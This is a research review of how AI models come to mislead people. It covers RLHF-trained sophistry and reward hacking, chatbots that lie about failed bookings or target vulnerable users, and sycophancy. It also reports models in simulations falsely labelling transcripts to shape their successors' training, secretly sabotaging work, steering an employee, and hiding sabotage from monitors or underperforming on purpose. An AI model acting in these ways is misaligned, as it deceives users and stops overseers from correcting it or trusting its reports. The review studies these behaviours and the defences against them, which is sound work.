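Wen and colleagues' paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. In 2026, the ICLR blog track published a re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they ran the reading task with the general reward model, the reward score rose while accuracy slipped, as in the original study. But each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The starting model released by the original team already answered B 88.5% of the time.

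They found two faults that could explain this. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument. Without the passage, it could not check which answer was correct, so it could reward an argument for sounding good, and it did not penalise invented quotations. The task-specific reward model did not see the passage either. It learned from the judgements of people who, according to Chandna and colleagues, also did not see the full passage but had a tool that showed them which quotations were genuine.

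The model in training also saw only the first few hundred tokens of each passage, about a tenth of the average length, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to determine the answer. It classified 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as insufficient. Given the full passages, GPT-4o picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so it was a reasonably good judge of the task.

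The model scored about 52% before the training and about 50% after it, close to the 50% that guessing gives with two options. A model that can't find the answer but is rewarded for its argument can increase its reward only by arguing more convincingly. Wen and colleagues took the flat accuracy as a sign that training had favoured persuasion over truth, but the faults weaken that inference, because accuracy on questions the model couldn't answer would have stayed flat whatever the training favoured.

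In a control experiment, however, Wen and colleagues trained the reading model on true correctness, and its accuracy rose. If that run used the same shortened passages, they must have contained some useful information. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a shortened passage settled the answer unambiguously, but a passage that doesn't may still contain enough clues for a model to do better than guessing.

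### The repaired training

Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Llama-2-7B can process only 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama-3.1-8B. They also had the model reason before it answered, whereas the original had answered first and then justified its answer. According to the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, the new instructions also described a checker that marks each quotation as verified or unverified. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, so higher scores now coincided with more correct answers.

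This is strong evidence that the original result depends on the details of the training, but weaker evidence about which details matter. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing passages, but another of their runs suggests another cause. They restored both faults while keeping the new model and instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the combination of a rising score and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it. The researchers did not test those two changes separately, partly because each run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

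The answers in the extra run could still have been harmful, even without that combination. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only 1.8 points, and evaluators would hardly notice whether it fell slightly or stayed the same. It matters more to them whether wrong answers become more convincing, and the training curves can't show that.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would accept a larger share of the repaired model's errors after training. The model's higher accuracy doesn't rule this out. It gave about 51 wrong answers per 100 before training and 28 after it. Suppose its false positive rate had risen as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%. Evaluators would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong answers before training and 20 of the 28 after it. The model would be better overall, but evaluators would be much worse at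 spotting its remaining mistakes.

They also did not retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward model, though they saw no reason it would avoid the same problems. That reward model had not received the passage during training either.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training, but they found that the code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why evaluators found them hard to read. In the forum version, though, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming effect.

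The programming result is therefore the more reliable of the two. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the score was connected to correctness, since a program that fails a simple test is wrong. But the two easy tests left a lot unchecked. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing every test, correctness rose, and evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. A developer who uses thorough tests should expect less of this problem than one who uses only the tests a hurried reviewer would try.

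### Was it still unintended?

Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that they had deliberately included flaws in the reward to reproduce a problem under controlled conditions. They argued that the deception of human evaluators was still unintended, because they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or directly rewarded it for deceiving. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate a realistic situation in which people don't have time to check a long source. They defended the shortened passages by pointing out that popular training software often cuts off long text, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it.

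The comparison with hurried judges is reasonable up to a point, since people who rate chatbot answers often can't verify them. But a person with three minutes and the passage can check a quotation or two, and Wen and colleagues' readers rejected more than half of the starting model's wrong answers. A reward model without the passage can't do either, so training with one would reward invented evidence more than training with a hurried human would.

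The comparison also doesn't justify shortening the model's own text, because that limits the information available to the model rather than what its judge can check. Someone with a modest budget might also shorten the text, but Chandna and colleagues point out that models that could process the whole passage were already available when the paper appeared.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the experiment is closer to intended sophistry, which researchers produce on purpose. Wen and colleagues accept that intention is a matter of degree. The label matters less than whether ordinary training also pairs a model that lacks the answer with a judge who can't check it. That could happen on many difficult questions, such as an open scientific problem or a report on documents that the judge hasn't read. The reading experiment may be a fair guide to such cases, but it is a poor guide to questions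 that the model can answer and the judge can check.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect wrong programs. Earlier research had used a probe to pick out bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when its input contained a secret trigger. Wen and colleagues' probe distinguished those programs from sound ones almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing at identifying wrong programs from their own model. Deliberate sabotage may leave a signal that ordinary mistakes don't. If a model has no internal record that its program is wrong, a probe can't detect the error, however convincing the program looks.

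The critique concerns how the models were trained, so the findings about human evaluators still hold. Evaluators who were short of time, but had an incentive to be right, accepted more errors from the trained models than from the same models before training. The critique doesn't settle how often normal RLHF would produce similar models, and three comparisons on two small models couldn't have shown that even if the training had been faultless.

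Giving evaluators more time might reduce the problem but probably wouldn't remove it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people who checked an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always correct. Participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### A shop assistant that knew the facts

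No one appears to have published a repeat of the human study with repaired training. The closest extension with real people is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot had a complete table of each product's features, so it did not have to guess as Wen and colleagues' reading model did. The shoppers could not see the features and had to ask the chatbot about them.

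Liang and colleagues trained one version of a shopping chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, as RLHF usually does. They argue that such a rating reflects the outcome the shopper expects, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. If it says a television has the 8K resolution the shopper needs, the shopper leaves satisfied whether or not this is true. The researchers trained a second version on ratings given after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. False claims no longer helped the chatbot, because the rating depended on the product.

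They then had 200 people make purchases with one of the two versions. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the chosen product met it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight away (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
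| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A value of −1 means the product lacked the required feature, 0 means the person bought nothing, and 1 means the person bought the cheapest suitable product. People liked the two versions almost equally until they found out what they had bought. With the version trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction right after the conversation had no detectable relationship with the value of the purchase.

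This result answers part of the criticism of the reading experiment, because ignorance can't explain false claims when the model has the correct information. But it doesn't repeat the original test, since the ratings used in training came from another language model standing in for shoppers, and no participant used the chatbot as it was before training. The human results therefore show that one kind of feedback produced a much more misleading chatbot than the other, but not how much either kind changed the chatbot. In the simulations, which tracked the chatbot during training, satisfaction rose and the value of purchases fell.

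Shoppers also had no way to check the chatbot's claims before they decided, whereas Wen and colleagues' readers could search the passage. The shopping experiment is therefore a better model of someone asking about a product they can't examine than of an evaluator who has the evidence.

### Answers that are merely hard to check

Evaluators can become less accurate even when the model isn't trained on their approval. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, an earlier study from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model improved, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

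This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' control, in which training on correctness did little to mislead people. The two experiments used different tasks and time limits, and Kirchner and colleagues continued training until the solutions became very hard to read. Evaluators can make more errors simply because they can't read the answers. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, is a better measure of how convincing wrong answers are, because evaluators may reject a wrong answer they can't follow.

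Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether errors that fool a machine fool people. They rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept as correct. Over successive rounds, as the small model became harder to fool, the errors that still fooled it became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them. This supports the second part of Wen and colleagues' hypothesis, that people can share the weaknesses a model exploits in an automatic judge. However, Kirchner and colleagues deliberately trained the model to deceive, and they describe this part of their human study as a pilot with design flaws.

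### Would a better reward model be enough?

Chandna and colleagues' repairs suggest that a simple remedy is to give the reward model the information it needs. This helps when the missing information is a passage that someone can supply, but it may not help with weaknesses that nobody has noticed yet.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model to correct the biases that a language model had exploited. Training against the new reward model failed in the same way, with scores on a separate benchmark rising at first and then declining while the reward score kept rising. Most of the exploits were new. The benchmark was automatic, and a human reader might have found the new exploits obvious. Still, the experiment makes it doubtful that one round of repairs would be enough.

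Rewarding persuasion without checking truth has more extreme effects. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. With a stubborn listener, invented claims in one test rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The reward in Wen and colleagues' reading task was similar in that the reward model did not have the passage, so it could assess how an argument sounded but not whether it was true.

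In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF on a broader measure of satisfaction produced a milder version of the same pattern. It raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating above 80%. On a test of political neutrality, vague qualifying phrases became about 10% more common and paltering (misleading people with true statements) about 4% more common. As the experiments on manipulative cues showed, more misleading language does not establish that more people were misled.

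Studies of released models give the closest evidence on how common the problem is in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) found a mild form of it in open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters that had gone through ordinary post-training and that nobody had set out to corrupt. These models are larger and more typical than those of Wen and colleagues, but the study observed only the models' behaviour. To learn whether post-training also makes errors more convincing, researchers would have to show people wrong answers that a model gave to the same questions before and after that training, and compare how many they accept.

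## Do models mislead people when nobody tells them to?

The chatbot that persuaded investors to choose the worse fund had instructions to promote it, and the same model nearly always picked the better fund when asked neutrally. Most experiments on covert steering relied on such instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model that promotes a bad product when told to may only be doing what it was trained to do.

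Even when nobody tells a model to mislead people, training can give it that aim by rewarding it when people approve of its answers. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed this effect, but a fault in the set-up leaves its size uncertain. The aim may also come from values the model has acquired that conflict with its task.

### Learning whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win the approval of simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the updated chatbot.

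In some conversations, the user wanted to book a trip or a restaurant table, and the booking system returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, to question whether the user really wanted to go, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful habits that users were tempted to resume. The original model did almost none of this, and the behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

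Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The researchers therefore ran a version of the personal-problem conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded this behavior, and gave the chatbot a stored profile of each user. The chatbot learned to behave badly mainly with that 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot helped the user whose profile described him as independent with his anger, but told the one described as gullible that other people were to blame.

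A simplified example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of harmful encouragement:

| What the chatbot does | Approvals from the 98 | Approvals from the 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| Encourages everyone's harmful habits | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives each user what that user approves of | 98 | 2 | 100 |

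If the chatbot can't tell the users apart, it earns the most approval by giving everyone sound advice. Once it can, it earns slightly more by treating them differently, and training pushes it to do so. This is also hard to spot, because only 2% of these conversations are bad. Someone who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no bad ones (0.98<sup>50</sup>).

The profiles made the susceptible users easy to identify. In follow-up experiments where half the users were susceptible, the chatbot could also identify them from subtle differences in their first message, or from their second message when the first contained no clues, though it sometimes found this slightly harder.

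Standard tests missed much of the change. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original on any of the three. This would be expected if the bad behaviour depends on a cue that the test questions don't contain.

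Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the test scores, so a developer relying on those scores would have been falsely reassured. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users will probably discover a false booking eventually, but they may never learn that a chatbot raised doubts about a film festival because the booking system had failed.

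Nobody told the chatbot to mislead anyone, but the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward it for doing so. The experiment is strong evidence that training will teach a chatbot to exploit a weakness in users' ratings if there is one. It is much weaker evidence of how many real users' ratings have such a weakness, or whether real people would have believed the chatbot.

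### Why users' ratings are easier to exploit

Developers have traditionally paid annotators to rate a model's answers. Companies also have a commercial reason to use ratings from users, which are free and reflect what users like, but user ratings give the model more to exploit.

Annotators usually rate answers to questions that someone else asked, so the model has no information about them and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users' messages, and any memory the chatbot has of earlier conversations, reveal their opinions, mood and weak points, so training can favour a different trick for each kind of user. The difference is smaller when annotators hold their own conversations with the model, because their messages also reveal something about them.

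Users also have a personal stake in the answer. A user who has just described a quarrel may rate a reply higher if it takes his side, while an annotator has no side in the quarrel. Users also normally rate a reply before they know how the advice turned out. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people liked a misleading shop assistant until they discovered what they had bought.

Williams and colleagues argue that annotators should be harder to fool than users, which would make Wen and colleagues' results a conservative estimate for training on user feedback. The reasoning about annotators is sound, but faults in Wen and colleagues' training may have made their figures too high, so they can't serve as a lower limit.

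### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it agreed with users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's memory of users also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI had earlier attributed the sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

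Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

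This resembles what happened in the simulations, but with real users and a far larger model. OpenAI used users' ratings in training, the model became more agreeable, and those same users' approval made the change look like an improvement. The case is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't report how the model would have behaved without the new reward.

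The episode also differs from covert steering because the flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days of the full release. A model that slanted its advice without changing its tone might have passed the same checks and stayed in use. OpenAI's account describes how the model talked to people but not what they did as a result, so we can't tell from it how many made worse decisions.

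### What agreement does to decisions

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how an agreeable chatbot affected people's choices. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each 10 of 30 decision problems, such as dividing money between savings and shares, giving money to a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Many had real money at stake.

Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some problems they then decided alone, and for others they discussed the problem with a chatbot for about three minutes. The researchers designed the chatbot's instructions to imitate those of an ordinary consumer product. In a third condition, the instructions also told the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The experiment produced about 10,000 conversations.

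Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for an option when the user was leaning towards it than when the user was leaning away from it. It was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 problems.

One might expect this to push people further in the direction they already favoured. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that it would. The opposite happened. The researchers compared the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions, and measured the gap between the two groups in standard deviations:

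| | No chatbot | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater likelihood of raising an argument on the user's side | | 29 points | 59 points |
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' final choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. So agreement affected people's choices, but something else in the ordinary chatbot outweighed it.

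The most likely explanation is that the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. Although 62% of its arguments supported the user, the other 38% did not, and someone leaning towards an option has probably thought less about the reasons against it. In problems with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors than people who decided alone. Extra thinking time is a less convincing explanation, because the effect depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger in problems where people thought for longer.

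The more sycophantic chatbot raised people's certainty that they had chosen well by more than the ordinary chatbot did. It apparently reduced their errors by less, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable, which gives companies some reason not to build one. The researchers tested 54 other models from eight companies as well. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time.

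This is good evidence that everyday sycophancy doesn't usually make people's choices more extreme after a short conversation. It doesn't rule out harm to someone who discusses the same grievance with a chatbot every night for months. Most of the problems were also impersonal, and people may be more receptive to flattery when they ask about a marriage than about a tax bill.

### Agreement is not an aim

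A sycophantic chatbot favours whichever option the user already prefers. A chatbot with an aim of its own favours the same option whatever the user prefers, as the advisers with hidden targets did. Both may leave out arguments the user needs, but they should affect a group of users differently. Suppose that half the users lean towards option A and half towards option B:

| | Users leaning towards A | Users leaning towards B |
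|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | pushed further towards A | pushed further towards B |
| Steering towards A | pushed further towards A | pushed towards A |
| Balanced information | often drawn towards B | often drawn towards A |

The ordinary chatbot's results fit the last row. People who had leaned towards higher numbers, such as giving or saving more, lowered their choices by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and people who had leaned towards lower numbers raised theirs by 0.10. The two shifts almost cancel out, so the chatbot didn't push people towards higher or lower numbers overall.

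That average could still hide steering on particular problems. If a chatbot encouraged everyone to give more to strangers and put less into shares, the two effects could offset each other in the average. Conlon and Schwardmann studied whether chatbots push people's choices further apart, so their main results can't settle whether the models favor particular choices on each problem. Comparing the average choice on each problem with and without the chatbot would test that better.

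### Models that changed the labels

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report for Anthropic, provides some of the clearest evidence of models pursuing aims that nobody gave them. It describes simulated workplaces in which current models' instructions conflicted with something the models treated as morally important.

In one experiment, models judged whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused for ethical reasons in all 18 transcripts, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to behave the same way. Five of Anthropic's Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of attempts. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the other model had refused, but called it compliant so that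 developers wouldn't train future models not to refuse in similar cases.

An unclear definition of compliance could explain some wrong labels, since a model that refuses an unethical order may be complying with a higher rule. To test this, the researchers kept the transcripts the same and reversed the consequence of the labels, so that developers would train against the transcripts labelled "compliant". Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. An unclear definition should have caused similar errors both times, so the consequence must have caused most of the original errors.

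Letting the judges decline reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The Claude models mostly declined, but several still chose the wrong label, in up to 27% of attempts. A stricter definition of compliance also greatly reduced the errors, and many of the judges then refused to give a label. Refusing is more honest than giving a false label, because the developer at least knows that a judgement is missing.

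Models from other companies gave the wrong label in 1% to 14% of attempts under the original conditions. This doesn't show that they are more trustworthy, because the refusals all came from a Claude model and concerned issues that Claude models tend to treat as important. The researchers didn't look as hard for issues that might lead the others to give wrong labels.

In another simulation, of a research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with work it objected to in 11 of 20 runs and presented the work as legitimate. One other model did something similar once, and the remaining ten never did. But with only 20 runs per model, a model that interfered this way 10% of the time would have a 12% chance of not doing it in any of them.

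The simulation that came closest to showing a model steering a person was set inside Anthropic, with invented staff and events. A Claude model believed the company was misrepresenting a safety result, and the model had run out of ways to raise the matter itself. It gave one employee evidence, kept reminding her what was at stake and helped her word a message to outsiders. It also warned her about the risks and told her she didn't have to act, so its influence was partly open. What it told her was true within the story. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count how often models steered people like this, because each step could look reasonable by itself.

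Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so their rates don't measure the chance of similar behaviour in ordinary use. A model may also act differently if it suspects a test, and Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that its scenario might be a test in 12 of its 20 runs. This suspicion can make a model behave better than it otherwise would. In related research that Lynch and colleagues mention, suppressing an older Claude model's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate in a simulation from 0% to about 7%.

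### Developers' own tests

Developers also test models on more ordinary work and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports released with a model. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

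These tasks are more typical than the scenarios Lynch and colleagues constructed, so the comparison is more relevant to everyday use. But the tasks may seldom give a model a reason to mislead anyone. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on mundane tasks. That objection is fair if the conclusion is that the model would behave well under pressure. It is weaker against the narrower claim that the new model misbehaves less often than the old one in routine work, although the counts leave out any misbehaviour that the monitoring system misses.

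The system card also reports that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes hide sabotage from OpenAI's monitors, and can deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of capability. They still matter for judging propensity, because a low number of flags is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model is better at avoiding detection.

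Less than four weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, staying within its authorised task and reporting its own actions, according to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026).

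IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes "deception" here fairly narrowly, as the model's failure to give an accurate account of what it had done. Such a false report can mislead a supervisor, but a model could give one without also talking customers into bad purchases, or the reverse.

The cancellation shows that newer models don't always behave better, and that a developer's tests can catch a decline before release. Because some of the worst models are never released, the behaviour of released models may understate how often training produces a deceptive one.

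### From misleading statements to misled people

Almost none of these tests measured whether a real person was fooled. Language models played the users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and a language model played the employee in Anthropic's simulation. Nobody relied on the false labels. OpenAI's flags record what a model did, but they don't show whether anyone believed it.

This matters when comparing models, because the number of people misled depends on two rates:

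share of tasks in which someone is misled = share with a misleading report × share of those reports that people believe.

A test that counts misleading reports, but not whether people believe them, can rank a model as safer even though it misleads people more often. Suppose an older model gives a misleading report in 5% of tasks and people believe a fifth of those reports, so it misleads someone in 1% of tasks. If a newer model gives a misleading report in only 2% of tasks but people believe all of them, it misleads someone in 2% of tasks, twice as often as the older model.

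The second rate could well rise as models improve, since a more capable model can describe its work more plausibly. Developers could measure it by running a human study like the one by Wen and colleagues, using accurate and misleading reports that current models wrote without being told to mislead.

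## What helps people detect or resist covert steering?

Researchers have tried to help people protect themselves from covert steering. An aid might help someone notice steering, resist it, or keep accepting good advice, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at the others. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted. Someone who ignored every chatbot would resist steering but would also miss good advice from honest ones.

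### Why general suspicion doesn't improve detection

A warning can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling which advisers to suspect. Suppose that 1,000 people each consult an adviser, and 100 of the advisers are steering. A warning then raises suspicion by 30 percentage points, whether or not the adviser is honest:

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
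| Suspicious, among the 100 with a steering adviser | 20 | 50 |
| Suspicious, among the 900 with an honest adviser | 45 | 315 |
| Share of suspicious people who are right | 31% | 14% |

An aid that makes people equally more suspicious of honest and steering advisers puts more of the steered people on guard, which may protect them, but it also makes a suspicious person less likely to be right. To improve detection, an aid has to raise suspicion of steering advisers by more than it raises suspicion of honest ones.

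In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, ignoring the chatbot would have made investors 29.3 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when the chatbot promoted the worse one, but 23.5 points less likely when it promoted the better one. Ignoring every such chatbot would therefore improve choices on average only if more than about 45% of them promoted the worse fund (23.5 ÷ (23.5 + 29.3)). Tests of aids for detecting or resisting steering can measure the harm from rejecting good advice only if some participants receive good advice, and most tests so far have used only advisers that were trying to steer.

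### A four-sentence warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a very short AI literacy lesson. They told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Participants then talked to a model instructed to change their opinion, usually by arguing against the view they already held. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

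Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The conversations didn't change opinions much to begin with, so on a scale from 0 to 100 this was a reduction of only 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would argue. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, but the experiment found no evidence that it worked better than the general one. In a political argument, people can usually work out the model's side after a message or two. Investors in the fund experiment couldn't, so a specific warning might add more there.

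The warning had no detectable effect on people's trust in generative AI, which fell by less than one point out of 100. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that warned people would still accept a sound argument. Every model had been instructed to argue a side, so the experiments couldn't test whether the warning helped people tell a slanted adviser from a fair one.

Other warnings have been less effective. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message about partisan bias weakened ChatGPT's influence by a smaller proportion. Neither disclosing the bank's bonus nor labelling products as sponsored had a detectable benefit. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, warning people about slanted autocomplete suggestions, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

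One possible explanation is that people resist advice more easily when they already have an alternative. A person can reject a political argument and keep her old opinion, but an investor who rejects a recommendation has to work out the fees herself. The autocomplete result doesn't fit this explanation well, since those writers could also have kept their old opinions. Perhaps people find it harder to discount an argument they helped write.

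### Marking manipulative tactics as they appear

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that pointed out manipulation to users, rather than warning them before the conversation and leaving them to find it. The 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, such as overwork or trusting companies with personal data. The chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had hidden instructions to move them towards a harmful belief.

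For 238 participants, the DISARM interface interrupted the conversation after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might influence them, and the hidden motive it might serve. The other 250 participants used the same chatbot without any of these features.

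Participants rated a statement about their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Ratings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal among people without the DISARM interface, compared with 3.3 points among those with it, a difference of 12 points with a margin of error of about 4. DISARM users also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.30), so the interface seems to have helped people notice and resist the steering.

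The researchers then revealed the chatbot's hidden incentive and asked everyone to rate the advice again:

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Without DISARM, before the reveal | Without DISARM, after | With DISARM, before | With DISARM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

After learning about the adviser's hidden incentive, people without DISARM became more critical, but they were still more willing to act on the advice than DISARM users had been before they learned about the incentive. Telling people afterwards that an adviser had a hidden aim may not undo its influence.

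The result shows how well accurate tags can work, but an ordinary product couldn't yet supply them. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

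The experiment also could not measure a false alarm rate, because nobody talked to an honest adviser. DISARM users may have become more suspicious of AI assistants in general. Their rating of whether such assistants have users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 to 4.18 by the end, while the other group's rating hardly changed.

It is also unclear how much the tags contributed, because Smith and colleagues tested them together with the opening notice and the explanations. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning alone halved the effect of political persuasion. Some participants may also have reported smaller changes to avoid seeming gullible, since the interface had just told them that the chatbot was manipulating them.

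### Alerts from a separate monitor

AI Watchdog works from the text of the conversation, as a real product would have to. A separate language model checks each reply for flattery, brand bias, claims to have human feelings, topics introduced without the user's request, and harmful suggestions. When it finds one, an animated dog barks, names the suspected problem and asks the user to reconsider.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it with 150 Americans, who planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot had instructions to use one of the five behaviours in 10 of its 28 replies. Participants could click a flag on any reply they found manipulative, and each of the 10 replies led to a choice in which they could follow the chatbot's suggestion or not. There were 30 people in each of five groups:

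| Aid | Scripted manipulative replies flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing a manipulative message | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts produced a statistically significant drop in compliance, of 18 percentage points. The groups were too small to show that these alerts work better than a briefing, and a larger experiment might well find that both help. Requiring a written reply had no detectable benefit, although the researchers expected that version to work best.

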